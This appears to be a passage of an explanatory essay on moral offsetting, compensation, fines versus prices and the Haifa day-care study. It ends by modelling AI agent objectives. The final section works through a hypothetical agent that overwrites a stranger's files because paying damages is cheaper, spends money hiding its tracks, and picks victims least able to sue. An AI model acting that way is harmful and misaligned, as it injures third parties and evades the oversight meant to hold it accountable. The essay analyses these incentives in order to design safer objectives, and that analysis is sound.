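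Money alone doesn't justify the harm in any of these cases. Bazargan-Forward denies that future payment could ever reduce a harm's moral weight to zero, even if the victim would have been indifferent between keeping the arm and taking the money. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who wrote that such treatment "pushes the victim along her indifference curve". A person may care very little which of two options she gets and still have the right to choose. The $200,000 can make the harm permissible only because two other people's arms need saving. If someone's arm were broken for fun, the victim would be owed the same money, but paying it would not justify the harm.

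The payment must also reach the right person. According to Bazargan-Forward, the United States Congress set aside $10 million in fiscal year 2019 in civilian aid for Afghans who had suffered from the war, about 65 times what the Defense Department spent there on payments to individuals it had harmed. Much of the aid went to projects rather than to particular victims. He considers the aid worthwhile humanitarian work, but says that building a hospital doesn't repay a family for the loss of a child, except to the extent that the family benefits from it.

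### Doing good to someone else

Many people try to make up for harm by helping somebody other than the victim. Askell's *Can we offset immorality?* begins with simpler cases, in which the benefit goes to the person affected. Someone who takes a housemate's yoghurt and replaces it before the housemate gets home has prevented any harm. Someone who breaks a promise to attend a friend's game and takes the friend out to dinner instead, which the friend might even prefer, has compensated for the harm rather than prevented it.

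Her third case is buying a steak. Suppose the purchase encourages farmers to raise more cows that will have bad lives, causing 10 units of expected harm. The buyer can't help the cow that will suffer, because nobody can tell which one it is. But a $50 donation to an effective animal charity would create 50 units of expected wellbeing. If only total harm and benefit matter, eating the steak and donating is better than doing neither. By the same logic, the buyer could save $20 by giving $30 to a charity for humans instead, if that did as much good.

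The obvious objection is that the buyer could donate the $50 and skip the steak. Askell answers that this may be irrelevant if the buyer wouldn't donate without the steak. Philosophers disagree about whether people should choose based on what they would actually do later or what they could do later. She is more troubled that the same reasoning seems to allow theft or torture if the donation is big enough. She answers that, in practice, people may at best offset trivial wrongs, because a society in which people offset serious ones would be terrible to live in and those who got into the habit would probably do a lot of damage. But these reasons depend on how the world happens to be, which she thinks should worry anyone who cares only about total harm.

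The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* that whether a wrong can be offset depends on its kind, not its size. A power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year does a great deal of damage, yet he can't imagine anyone objecting if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does much less damage, but donating to prevent other people's spitting wouldn't make it acceptable. He explains that some acts only make the world worse, which people can offset, while others also break the moral rules that let people trust each other, and offsetting the damage doesn't make up for breaking those rules.

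This sorts the examples neatly, but it depends heavily on convention. Alexander puts eating meat in the offsettable category because no shared rule forbids it. He concedes that activists trying to establish one might disagree. More seriously, the absence of a rule may only show that the victims had no say in making the rules, which is certainly true of cows and people who haven't been born yet.

Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, asks which moral theories allow offsetting. His example is Jeff, who works out that a year of eating meat does as much harm as a $200 donation would prevent, and so eats meat and donates an extra $200. If Jeff must do the most good he can, he should donate and also stop eating meat. If he must only do enough good over his whole life, the donation might make eating meat permissible. The donation makes no difference if eating meat breaks a strict duty of the kind Immanuel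 Kant described, because a good deed toward one individual doesn't change how Jeff treats another.

Even where offsetting can't make an act right, Foerster thinks it can sometimes offset the blame, so that Jeff ends up no worse a person overall. Jeff deserves some praise to set against the blame if he donates partly because he cares about the animals, but little or none if he donates only to keep his own record clean. This may be true of many people who offset, but it does nothing for whoever was harmed.

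Philosophers have examined carbon offsetting more closely than any other case, because the benefit sometimes seems to cancel the harm itself. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson distinguish four things that people call offsetting. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot.

| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the harm | Catches the brick before it lands | Gemma, whose foot is never hurt |
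| Compensating the victim | Pays Gemma's hospital bills and helps around her house | Gemma, after the injury |
| Preventing similar harm to others | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Bricklayers |
| Doing some other good | Gives to UNICEF | Children and mothers in poor countries |

They also describe an arsonist, Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety improvements that save at least as many lives elsewhere. His donation is like the one for bricklayers, and it plainly doesn't make the fire acceptable. Defenders of carbon offsetting, such as the philosopher John Broome, have said that offsetting is more like catching the brick. If a traveller's flight adds a ton of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and the traveller pays to remove a ton, the total stays the same and nobody suffers.

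John and colleagues reply that the weather is too chaotic for offsetting to prevent the harm. Moving even a few kilograms of gas changes where and when storms form decades later. Emitting a ton over the Atlantic in May and capturing a ton in the Congo Basin in June therefore leads to different storms than doing neither, and these will kill some people who would otherwise have lived and spare others who would otherwise have died. A factory that filters the carbon out of its own chimney does prevent the harm, because the gas never gets out, but a traveller who plants trees on another continent has harmed some people and helped others, as Marvin did.

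Marvin's case still differs greatly from the traveller's. His donation does nothing for the family, who face certain death. The traveller doesn't know whom the changed weather will hurt, and if the offset works, nobody's risk is higher than before. John and colleagues test this idea with a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians, then has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still acts wrongly. But unlike the traveller, she was trying to kill people, and that may be why her case is so clear. A better comparison might be someone who does something slightly dangerous for fun and removes an equal danger to the same people.

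*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) gives an example close to this. An evil man is about to give a stranger an electric shock, which will hurt more the more weight there is on a scale. The scale holds seven one-pound weights. A passer-by with a red weight would like a blue one, so she puts her red weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. The shock will be exactly as painful as before, and she seems to have done nothing wrong. But her red weight still adds to the pain, just as the other six weights do.

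Deigan concludes that the usual rule against doing harm is slightly wrong, and he would replace it with a rule against making a net addition to any particular harm. The passer-by obeys this rule. So does someone who puts 10 milligrams of poison in a well that already contains 100, along with an enzyme that neutralizes at least 10. But a person who prevents the evil man's shock and then gives the stranger an equally painful one breaks the rule, because the new shock is a separate harm and all of it comes from that person. Marvin also breaks the rule, because his donation does not reduce the harm of his fire.

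The rule is strict even when both harms fall on the same person. Deigan thinks one may not make a shock longer but less intense without the victim's consent, even if the new shock is no worse overall. He admits it's hard to explain why swapping one shock for an identical one should matter so much when swapping weights doesn't matter at all.

Whether a flight passes his test depends on what counts as the same harm. Deigan thinks carbon offsetting might pass, since the damage depends on the total concentration of carbon dioxide, much as the shock depends on the total weight. Offsetting fails the test if the relevant harms are particular storms that hit particular people, as John and colleagues believe. The answer is easier when the benefit clearly goes to different people. The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity imagine a town with two rivers, each flowing to a different village.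 Someone who pollutes one river and cleans the other puts one village at greater risk, and the people there don't benefit from the cleaner river.

John and colleagues also offer a more general argument against making up for wrongs by helping other people. Suppose a good deed can offset at least one small wrong. It would be arbitrary if no good deed could offset a slightly worse wrong, so a larger good deed should offset that one too. Repeating this step enough times leads from the small wrong to arson. Anyone who thinks Marvin's fire can't be offset must therefore either accept a sharp and arbitrary cut-off or deny that the small wrong could be offset.

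The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. People don't usually conclude that there are no heaps. A defender of small offsets could likewise say that the boundary is blurred but that arson is still well beyond it.

### Harms that nobody can pay for

The philosopher Saul Smilansky noticed that the compensation a wrongdoer owes grows as the injury gets worse but, oddly, disappears when the victim dies. A driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg might owe $50,000. If the pedestrian will need care for the rest of their life, the driver might owe $5 million. If the pedestrian dies, the driver can no longer compensate them at all, because no payment can make a dead person better off.

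In practice, the driver would usually owe the pedestrian's family something, but as compensation for the family's own loss. If the pedestrian had no family or dependants, there might be nobody to pay, and the driver would owe less for killing the pedestrian than for breaking their leg. Punishment could make up the difference when the driver deserves it, but not when the killing was justified, as it might be if the woman's bomb had killed the bystander instead of breaking an arm. It's hard to believe that she could owe nothing for killing the bystander if she would have owed a great deal for breaking the arm.

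A possible answer is that people who cause a harm they can't compensate have a duty to promote the general good instead. Since the driver can't pay the dead pedestrian, the driver would have to give the money to whatever does the most good for others. This removes the incentive to prefer a dead victim to an injured one, and it fits the common feeling that someone who accidentally kills a person should do something worthwhile with their life.

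This duty resembles offsetting in some ways, but it arises only because the harm has happened and nothing better is possible, so it gives nobody permission to cause the harm. Marvin may well have had a duty to pay for fire safety after he burned down the house, as well as a duty not to burn it down, however much he was prepared to pay.

The proposal leaves some things unexplained. Compensation is something one person owes another, so if the money goes to strangers, it isn't clear in what sense the driver still owes it to the pedestrian. It might be more respectful to support something the pedestrian cared about, even if that did less good. Someone also has to decide on the amount, which can't be full compensation because no sum fully compensates for a death. One could at least set a minimum, so that causing a death never costs less than causing the most serious survivable injury.

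Sometimes a victim's family could take the money but refuses it. Bazargan-Forward quotes a Pakistani father whose son had died in a drone strike: "I don't want to sell my son." Nobody should press the father to accept the money, but his refusal doesn't make it permissible for those who killed his son to keep it. If uncompensable harm does create a duty to promote the general good, they would still have to spend the money on helping someone else.

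## When does a payment become a price for doing harm?

Few philosophers think that paying for a harm makes it permissible, but someone who cares only about the amount owed may not see a difference between paying for a harm and being allowed to cause it. In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 lecture, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, advised students to look at the law as such a person would. Holmes called him the "bad man". He wants to know what the courts will do to him and doesn't care whether anyone calls his conduct wrong, so a $100 fine is the same to him as a $100 tax.

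To Holmes's bad man, a promise to deliver goods means only that he must deliver them or pay damages. According to *Holmes's Path*, a later commentary, he sees a contract as an option to do either. *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* traces the idea to an 1872 article by Holmes.

Holmes extended the point beyond contracts. Some statutes let mill owners flood their neighbours' land if they paid for the damage. Someone who wrongfully took a neighbour's property and couldn't return it also had to pay what it was worth. Leaving criminal law aside, Holmes could think of only two minor legal rules that treated the wrongful taking differently from the permitted one. He thought the bad man's attitude helped lawyers predict what courts would do, but he wasn't recommending that people adopt it.

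### Efficient breach

Economists later turned the description into something closer to advice. Suppose a company has agreed to rent its computers to a laboratory for $10,000. The rental is worth $12,000 to the laboratory, but another customer then offers $15,000. If the company breaks the contract and pays the laboratory $2,000 in damages, it keeps $13,000 instead of $10,000. Economists call this an efficient breach because the laboratory still gets the $2,000 it expected to gain, and the computers go to the customer who values them more.

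The company could have asked first, though. The laboratory might have given up its booking for $3,500, which would have left both better off. By breaking the contract and paying, the company keeps the whole $3,000 of extra value, as Bird did in the forced swap on the gym's waiting list. Defenders of efficient breach reply that negotiation takes time and that the laboratory might demand nearly all of the gain. Their case therefore depends on how difficult bargaining would be.

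Courts also treat a breach as more than a choice between two permitted options. If the new customer talked the company into breaking its contract, the laboratory may be able to sue the new customer. That would make little sense if the company had merely exercised an option, since persuading a passenger to return a refundable ticket doesn't wrong the airline.

Deliberate trespass gives a clearer example. In the 1990s, the Wisconsin company Steenberg Homes wanted to deliver a mobile home across a snowy field owned by an elderly couple, the Jacques. The Jacques refused several times, and the company crossed anyway. The field was unharmed, so there was no loss to compensate. A jury awarded the Jacques $1 for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld the award in 1997. The judges doubted that the usual $30 penalty would have deterred the company.

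In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, Migotti rejects the argument that penalties and prices are the same because both attach costs to actions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier objected that Holmes's approach ignores people who want to know what the law requires so that they can do it. They need to know whether the law forbids them to cross the Jacques' field or only makes them pay if they do.

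### When asking costs too much

Even so, the law often lets people take first and pay later. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, asked why the law doesn't protect every right with a property rule, which would require the holder's consent. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that under a liability rule, someone who values a thing more than its holder does can instead force a transfer and pay damages.

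Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for liability rules is that bargaining can cost too much. They imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 parcels of land into a park. The 100,000 residents would each pay $100, or $10 million in total. The landowners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, so everyone could gain from a sale. But an owner who guesses that the town has $2 million to spare may hold out for more than $10,000. If enough owners do this, the town never gets its park. Residents can cause the same failure by pretending not to want a park so that others will pay for it.

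A public body can solve both problems by setting the price of the land and taxing the residents, but its price will be too low for some owners. One may really value a parcel at $12,000 for sentimental reasons, and nobody can easily tell that owner from a neighbour who is bluffing.

Accidents are an even stronger case for liability rules, because a driver can't bargain with every pedestrian in advance, as Nozick also noted. A thief could bargain, because he knows what he is going to take and from whom. Calabresi and Melamed argue that he should therefore pay more than the thing is worth, even if the police catch thieves every time. They call the extra amount an "undefinable kicker", which discourages people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them. Some rights, such as the right not to be a slave, have still stronger protection, since their holders can't sell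 them at all.

On this account, the agent at the gym looks more like the thief than the driver. It knew it was removing the person at the top of the list. It may have had no way to contact that person, but Bird could have asked the gym to pass on an offer.

### If agents make asking cheap

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining were free, people would trade rights until nobody could gain from another trade. Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could bring the world much closer to this. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them constantly. The agent of a family whose child has asthma quotes delivery trucks a price for driving down the street. Each truck's agent then decides whether to pay the family and its neighbours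 or take another route.

Others also expect bargaining to become cheaper. Obadia (2026), introducing a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding people, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity*, expect these costs to fall dramatically.

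If they are right, taking something and paying afterward becomes harder to excuse. Bird's agent could have asked the agents of everyone ahead of him whether they would swap places for $20 and gotten an answer within seconds. An agent that could have asked so easily but didn't has no good reason to expect the leniency that the law gives drivers. The same goes for efficient breach, because the computer company's agent could have negotiated a release from the contract before the new customer lost patience.

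Even when communication is easy, people can hide what they would accept. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each enter their minimum price privately, and software would then make one take-it-or-leave-it offer for them all. Everyone would get the same payment, which is meant to remove the reason to exaggerate. But if the payment depends on the highest minimum entered, an owner can still raise it by exaggerating. If the town instead fixes it in advance at $10,000 a parcel, a single owner who really wants $12,000 would block a park that would benefit the town by almost $2 million more than it costs the owners. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that problems of this kind can get worse as the number of people who must agree grows.

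To deal with stubborn owners, Krier would charge them for claiming very high values and make any group that vetoes a project reimburse those who lose by the veto. This may be sensible, but it moves away from consent, because people would have to pay to refuse. Calabresi and Melamed described a similar rule for pollution, under which neighbours may stop a factory from polluting only if they compensate its owner.

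Someone also has to decide who holds the right at the start. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash, and that people demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. He would let existing law and democratic politics decide who starts with which rights. He also thinks the state must forbid some harms, such as the release of a deadly pathogen, rather than leave them open to bargaining.

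Asking permission could itself become a nuisance. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that AI already lets job applicants send huge numbers of tailored CVs, which makes it harder for employers to find the right applicants. Nobody can ask permission for a harm they don't foresee. OpenAI's staff didn't plan for their agents to enter Hugging Face, so easier bargaining would not have led them to ask first. Liability rules will still be necessary for accidents like that one.

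### Prices and sanctions

A rule that makes people pay can still forbid what they did. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defined a price as what someone pays for doing something permitted and a sanction as what someone suffers for doing something forbidden. The two tend to affect behaviour differently because a price rises gradually with the amount of harm, while a sanction makes costs jump when someone crosses the legal limit.

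Suppose an operator's agent sends requests to someone else's website, and the *q*th request in each minute is worth 12 − 0.12*q* cents to the operator. With no rule, the agent sends 100 requests a minute, since any more would be worth nothing. If the website charges *t* cents a request, the agent stops where 12 − 0.12*q* = *t*. If the website instead forbids more than *L* requests a minute and fines the operator for each minute over the limit, the operator compares the fine with the gain from ignoring the limit, which is 0.06(100 − *L*)² cents a minute. For a limit of 50, that gain is $1.50.

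| Rule | Requests per minute |
|---|---|
| No rule | 100 |
| Price of 3 cents a request | 75 |
| Price of 6 cents a request | 50 |
| Limit of 50, fine of $1 | 100 |
| Limit of 50, fine of $3 | 50 |
| Limit of 50, fine of $6 | 50 |
| Limit of 40, fine of $3 | 40 |

Doubling the price changes what the agent does. With a $3 fine instead, moving the limit changes what the agent does, but doubling the fine has no effect. Cooter thought most people, like the operator facing a $3 fine, stay just within the law and so respond much more to a change in the legal standard than to a change in the penalty.

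Lawmakers can choose between a price and a sanction based on what they know. If they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is worthwhile, they should set a price and let people decide. If they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm well, they should forbid anything else and set a sanction well above what most people would gain by breaking the rule. Strict liability works much like a price, since the injurer pays more as the harm increases. Negligence works more like a sanction, since the injurer's costs jump when their care falls below the legal standard.

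Sanctions also usually become more severe when someone breaks a rule deliberately, while a shop charges the same amount whether a customer buys carelessly or deliberately. The bad man may see only two sums of money, but other people can learn from the larger one that they shouldn't make a habit of breaking the rule.

### The day-care centres

In the example above, a $1 fine is too small to work, but it does no damage. In Israel, a small fine seems to have made things worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The parents' contract did not mention any penalty.

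After four weeks, six centres chosen at random posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Principals added the fines to the monthly bill, normally 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before (weeks 1–4) | During (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
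|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled in the centres that charged the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The six centres had about 200 children, so late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in nine. Most parents still came on time on most days.

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late too often. Before the fine, parents didn't know, and they may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine led them to think that nothing worse than a 10-shekel charge would follow. Cancelling it didn't bring the old fear back, because parents had learned that the centre was lenient.

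The other explanation concerns social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once the favour had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked, and they still saw it as something to buy after the price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini summed up this last step as "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They said they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

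The fine was also low. A babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about what a babysitter would have charged for that time. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The teachers who stayed behind received none of the money, so the fine did not compensate them. Parents might have responded differently if they had known that the money went to the teacher, and they might even have come later because they felt less guilty.

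The economist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. In passages that Econlib quoted from *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005), he objected that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that the researchers had not let him speak to the teachers. He also blamed other economists for spreading an appealing result without examining it.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, responded with a new trial at ten centres over 18 weeks. They used the same fine and again kept four centres as controls. This time the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls, and one of the researchers confirmed with some parents that the centres collected the fine. Lateness again rose, and rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. The new trial answers some of Rubinstein's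 worries, but it isn't an independent replication, since the same two researchers ran it.

When other researchers described the day-care situation to online survey respondents, fines made the respondents less likely to say they would be late. Their answers returned to normal once the imagined fine ended, and a similar scenario about income tax produced the same pattern. People may not act as they say they would, so the surveys can't refute the records of what the Haifa parents did, but they do give a reason not to expect the same effect everywhere.

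In practice, charging for something often makes people do it less. In 2002, Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic bags, and shoppers used about 90 per cent fewer of them. Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that video-shop customers who had paid a late fee returned their next videos more promptly, and more so after a large fee, although the effect soon faded. Neither charge could have undermined a favour, since shoppers had always treated bags as free and the video shop had always charged for lateness.

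A laboratory experiment by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999) helps explain the difference. Participants played factory managers who had agreed to limit their emissions. Those who faced a weak penalty for cheating cooperated less than those who faced none, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision than an ethical one. A small penalty therefore seems most dangerous where people already hold back for moral reasons and the penalty draws their attention away from those reasons.

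### Moral licensing

Paying for harm could also encourage it by making people feel they have earned some bad behaviour, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, 46 students wrote a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then chose how much to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after unflattering ones.

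Later studies have given this result only weak support. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to reproduce the licensing effect three times, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. A year later, Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing with 7,397 participants and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero.

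Amanda Rotella and colleagues later combined more than a hundred experiments and found a much larger licensing effect when other people had watched the good deed than when nobody had. People who behave badly after a good deed may be relying more on their good reputation than on a clear conscience. If so, managers may feel freer to take risks when their company advertises its generous compensation than when it pays quietly.

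Few of these experiments involve people paying for the harm they do, but studies of household electricity come closer. Matthew Harding and David Rapson found that customers whose supplier promised to offset all their carbon emissions used 1 to 3 per cent more electricity. A home responsible for ten tons of carbon a year might therefore produce up to 0.3 tons more. If the offsets work, they also cover the extra, so total emissions still fall.

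Breaking a contract is a closer match, since the money goes to the person who loses. In 2010, Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found that people were more willing to break an imaginary contract for a better offer when the contract specified the damages in advance. Naming the sum seems to have made breach look like an available option. But in earlier work, she and Jonathan Baron found that people thought it wrong to break a contract deliberately even when the other side received full compensation. Holmes's bad man is therefore a poor description of how most people judge a breach, though specifying damages can move them somewhat toward his view.

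The order of harm and payment also matters. Uri Gneezy, one of the day-care researchers, and two colleagues found that people who had just acted dishonestly for money were more likely to give to charity than people who had acted honestly, especially if the chance came soon afterward. Guilt can make people generous after a wrong without having made the wrong more likely. The risk that payment will encourage harm is greater when people know the sum before they act.

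### Keeping a payment from looking like permission

Calling a payment a fine is not enough to stop people from treating it as a price, since the notices in Haifa used that word. Tim Kurz and colleagues found in 2014 that fines deterred people more when they were worded as punishment rather than compensation, and when people had to pay in public. This makes compensation hard to design, because the victim needs the money but the payer should not see it as a purchase. A court can help by stating separately that the act was forbidden and that the victim is owed money for it.

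Stating a prohibition seems to help even when it doesn't raise the penalty for disobeying. Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova had people play a game in which each group member could contribute to a shared fund. Participants gave more when the rules required a higher minimum contribution, although the financial incentives stayed the same. Raising the minimum partway through had only a temporary effect, which suggests that an announcement also needs some enforcement.

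A penalty that rises with repetition deals more directly with what the Haifa parents discovered, that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The centres could have charged 10 shekels the first time, 40 the second and then taken away the child's place. Many countries treat driving offences similarly, adding penalty points to a fine and suspending the licence of anyone who collects too many. Even a driver who can easily afford the fines can't pay to avoid suspension. A review by José Castillo-Manzano and Mercedes Castro-Nuño (2012) found that these systems at first cut accidents, deaths and injuries by 15 to 20 per cent, but that the benefit wore off within eighteen months. For an operator whose agents keep interfering with other people's bookings, the equivalent would be losing access to the booking system.

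An apology also distinguishes a payment from a purchase, because customers don't apologize for buying things. Most of the evidence is about how victims respond, not whether the person apologizing behaves better afterward. Johannes Abeler and colleagues studied 632 dissatisfied customers of a seller on eBay. About 45 per cent withdrew their bad review after an apology, compared with 23 per cent or fewer of those offered a few euros. In an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had been late, Basil Halperin and colleagues found that an apology alone did little, while a $5 coupon brought riders back. Riders who received several apologies spent less than they would have if the company had said nothing. An agent that sent the same apology with every payment would probably have the same problem.

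## What happens when compensation enters an AI agent's objective?

People who face a fine usually have other reasons to behave well, such as habit, guilt or the opinion of their neighbours. An AI agent has only its tendencies from training and its instructions. If those lead it to treat harm to strangers purely as an expense its principal may have to pay, it will act much like Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of the penalties he might face.

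Suppose an agent is running a company's calculations on a shared server that is almost full. It could finish tonight by overwriting a stranger's files, which would be worth $600 to the company. The files are recordings of the stranger's late father. A court would award $400 for them, but the stranger would have refused any offer below $900. The stranger has a 50% chance of finding out whose agent did it and making the company pay.

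Overwriting the files gives the company $600 and costs the stranger $900, so together they lose $300. Compensation changes how they share that loss but doesn't reduce it.

### Three objectives

An agent's objective is the score it tries to make as high as possible. Write *B* for the benefit to the principal, *H* for the harm to the third party and *C* for the compensation the principal pays. A designer could have the agent maximise any of these:

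- *B* − *C*, the benefit minus compensation
- *B* − *λH*, the benefit minus harm times a fixed weight *λ*, where paying the victim does not reduce *H*
- *B* alone, but only among actions for which *H* is no greater than a limit *d*

An agent that subtracts compensation expects to pay half of $400, or $200. Overwriting the files scores 600 − 200 = 400 and leaving them alone scores 0, so it overwrites them. It would do so even if it were certain to pay, since 600 − 400 = 200 is still more than 0. An agent that subtracts harm with a weight of 1 scores 600 − 900 = −300 for overwriting, so it leaves the files alone. An agent that may not do more than $100 of harm with any one action also leaves them alone. The agents' choices can change if finishing tonight is worth more or less.

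| Value of finishing tonight | Agent that subtracts compensation | Agent that subtracts harm | Agent with a $100 harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | Leaves the files | Leaves the files | Leaves the files |
| $600 | Overwrites them | Leaves the files | Leaves the files |
| $1,000 | Overwrites them | Overwrites them | Leaves the files |

Only the agent that subtracts compensation from its objective treats harm and payment as interchangeable. Suppose it could also finish tonight by renting extra storage. If it were sure of having to pay the stranger $400 for overwriting the files, it would rent the storage at any price below $400 and overwrite the files at any price above that, as though the stranger were another supplier. With an even chance of escaping payment, it would rent only for less than $200.

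For the agent that subtracts harm, no payment to the stranger can offset the loss of the files. But this also means the agent has no reason to pay once the files are gone. Its score is −300 whether the stranger receives $400 or nothing, and if the designer counts money spent against the benefit, paying lowers the score. An agent with a harm limit has no reason to pay either.

The designer would have to add a separate duty to repair, for example by having the agent maximise

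*B* − *C* − *λH* − *μ* × (harm not yet compensated).

If *λ* is 1 and *μ* is 2, each dollar of compensation lowers the agent's score by one point and prevents a two-point penalty. An agent that destroyed the files by mistake would therefore pay the stranger the full $900. Paying doesn't remove the *λH* term, though, so destroying the files on purpose and paying in full scores 600 − 900 − 900 = −1,200, far worse than leaving them alone. The agent should only lose points for failing to pay, because if it earned points for paying, it could raise its score by finding more people to harm.

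### The odds of getting away with it

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likelihood and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies his argument to training AI systems, where a reviewer catches bad behaviour only some of the time. If bad behaviour earns more reward on average than good behaviour, training makes it more common, even if the model's reasoning never involves rewards.

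A standard remedy is to multiply damages to make up for the cases in which nobody pays. If the harm is *h* and the chance of having to pay is *p*, the court awards *h*/*p*. In the example, it would award $800 instead of $400, which brings the expected payment back to $400. The agent would still overwrite the files, since $600 is more than $400. The stranger would get either $800 or nothing, when only $900 would have been acceptable.

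Damages above $1,200 would stop this agent, and damages of $1,800 would make the expected payment equal to the stranger's real loss of $900. But a court would have to know the real loss to set that amount, and the stranger has a reason to exaggerate it. Even damages of $1,800 would not restore the stranger's right to refuse, because an agent that stood to gain $1,000 would still go ahead.

When penalties are large, whether companies obey a law can depend more on the regulator's ability to catch offenders than on the size of the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a company can spend 100 million Indian rupees a year to comply with a data law or risk losing 3.5 billion in fines and reputation. If the chance of a breach that leads to punishment is 15 per cent, the expected loss is 525 million, so the company complies. It would comply at any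 chance above about 3 per cent.

Tracing a harmful AI agent to the account behind it may be difficult even when nobody is hiding. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured agent that checks prices by sending millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it for everyone else. That company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account it comes from.

An agent that subtracts compensation also has a reason to hide what it did. Suppose the agent on the server could spend $50 on covering its tracks and cut the chance of having to pay from one in two to one in ten. With damages of $400, its expected payment would fall from $200 to $40, so hiding would bring a net gain of $110. With damages of $800, the net gain would be $270. Multiplying the damages therefore makes hiding more attractive, and if the court responded by multiplying them again, it would strengthen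 that incentive.

The same agent would also pay less to victims who are less able to sue. Suppose the stranger has identified the company but has only an even chance of winning $400 in court, and suing would cost the stranger $150, win or lose. Suing is then worth $50 on average, so the stranger might accept a $60 settlement. A victim with the same odds but free legal help would hold out for at least $200. If the agent could choose whose files to overwrite, it would choose those of the person least able to afford a lawyer.

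### Limits on harm

A limit on harm avoids these problems as long as the agent measures harm honestly, because paying less doesn't make a forbidden action permissible. But almost everything an agent does carries some risk to somebody. An email can reach the wrong person, and one more request can overload a website. Someone has to set the limit above zero, because otherwise the agent could do almost nothing, much as Nozick thought that a ban on all risky acts would make ordinary life impossible.

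*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to limit harm in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest expected reward among those that keep expected harm within a limit. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up.

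In practice, a limit of this kind behaves much like a price. Suppose the agent on the server can do any of four jobs:

| Job | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat requests to a slow website | $300 | $100 | $3.00 |
| Email people who haven't asked to hear from the company | $200 | $100 | $2.00 |
| Use most of the server's memory for an hour | $100 | $100 | $1.00 |
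| Overwrite the stranger's files | $600 | $900 | $0.67 |

If total expected harm may not exceed $200, the agent does best by repeating the requests and sending the emails. It would choose the same jobs if it had no limit but had to pay $1.50 for every dollar of expected harm. Mathematicians call this implied price a Lagrange multiplier, and Kushwaha and colleagues say it can be read as the "price" of violating the limit. Many training methods search for it automatically, raising it while harm is above the limit and lowering it while harm is below. The price exists only inside the calculation, so victims receive no money.

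A limit and a fixed price still lead to different choices when circumstances change. If the benefit of every job triples, the agent with the $200 limit does the same two jobs as before. The agent that pays $1.50 per dollar of harm now does all four, which raises its expected harm from $200 to $1,200.

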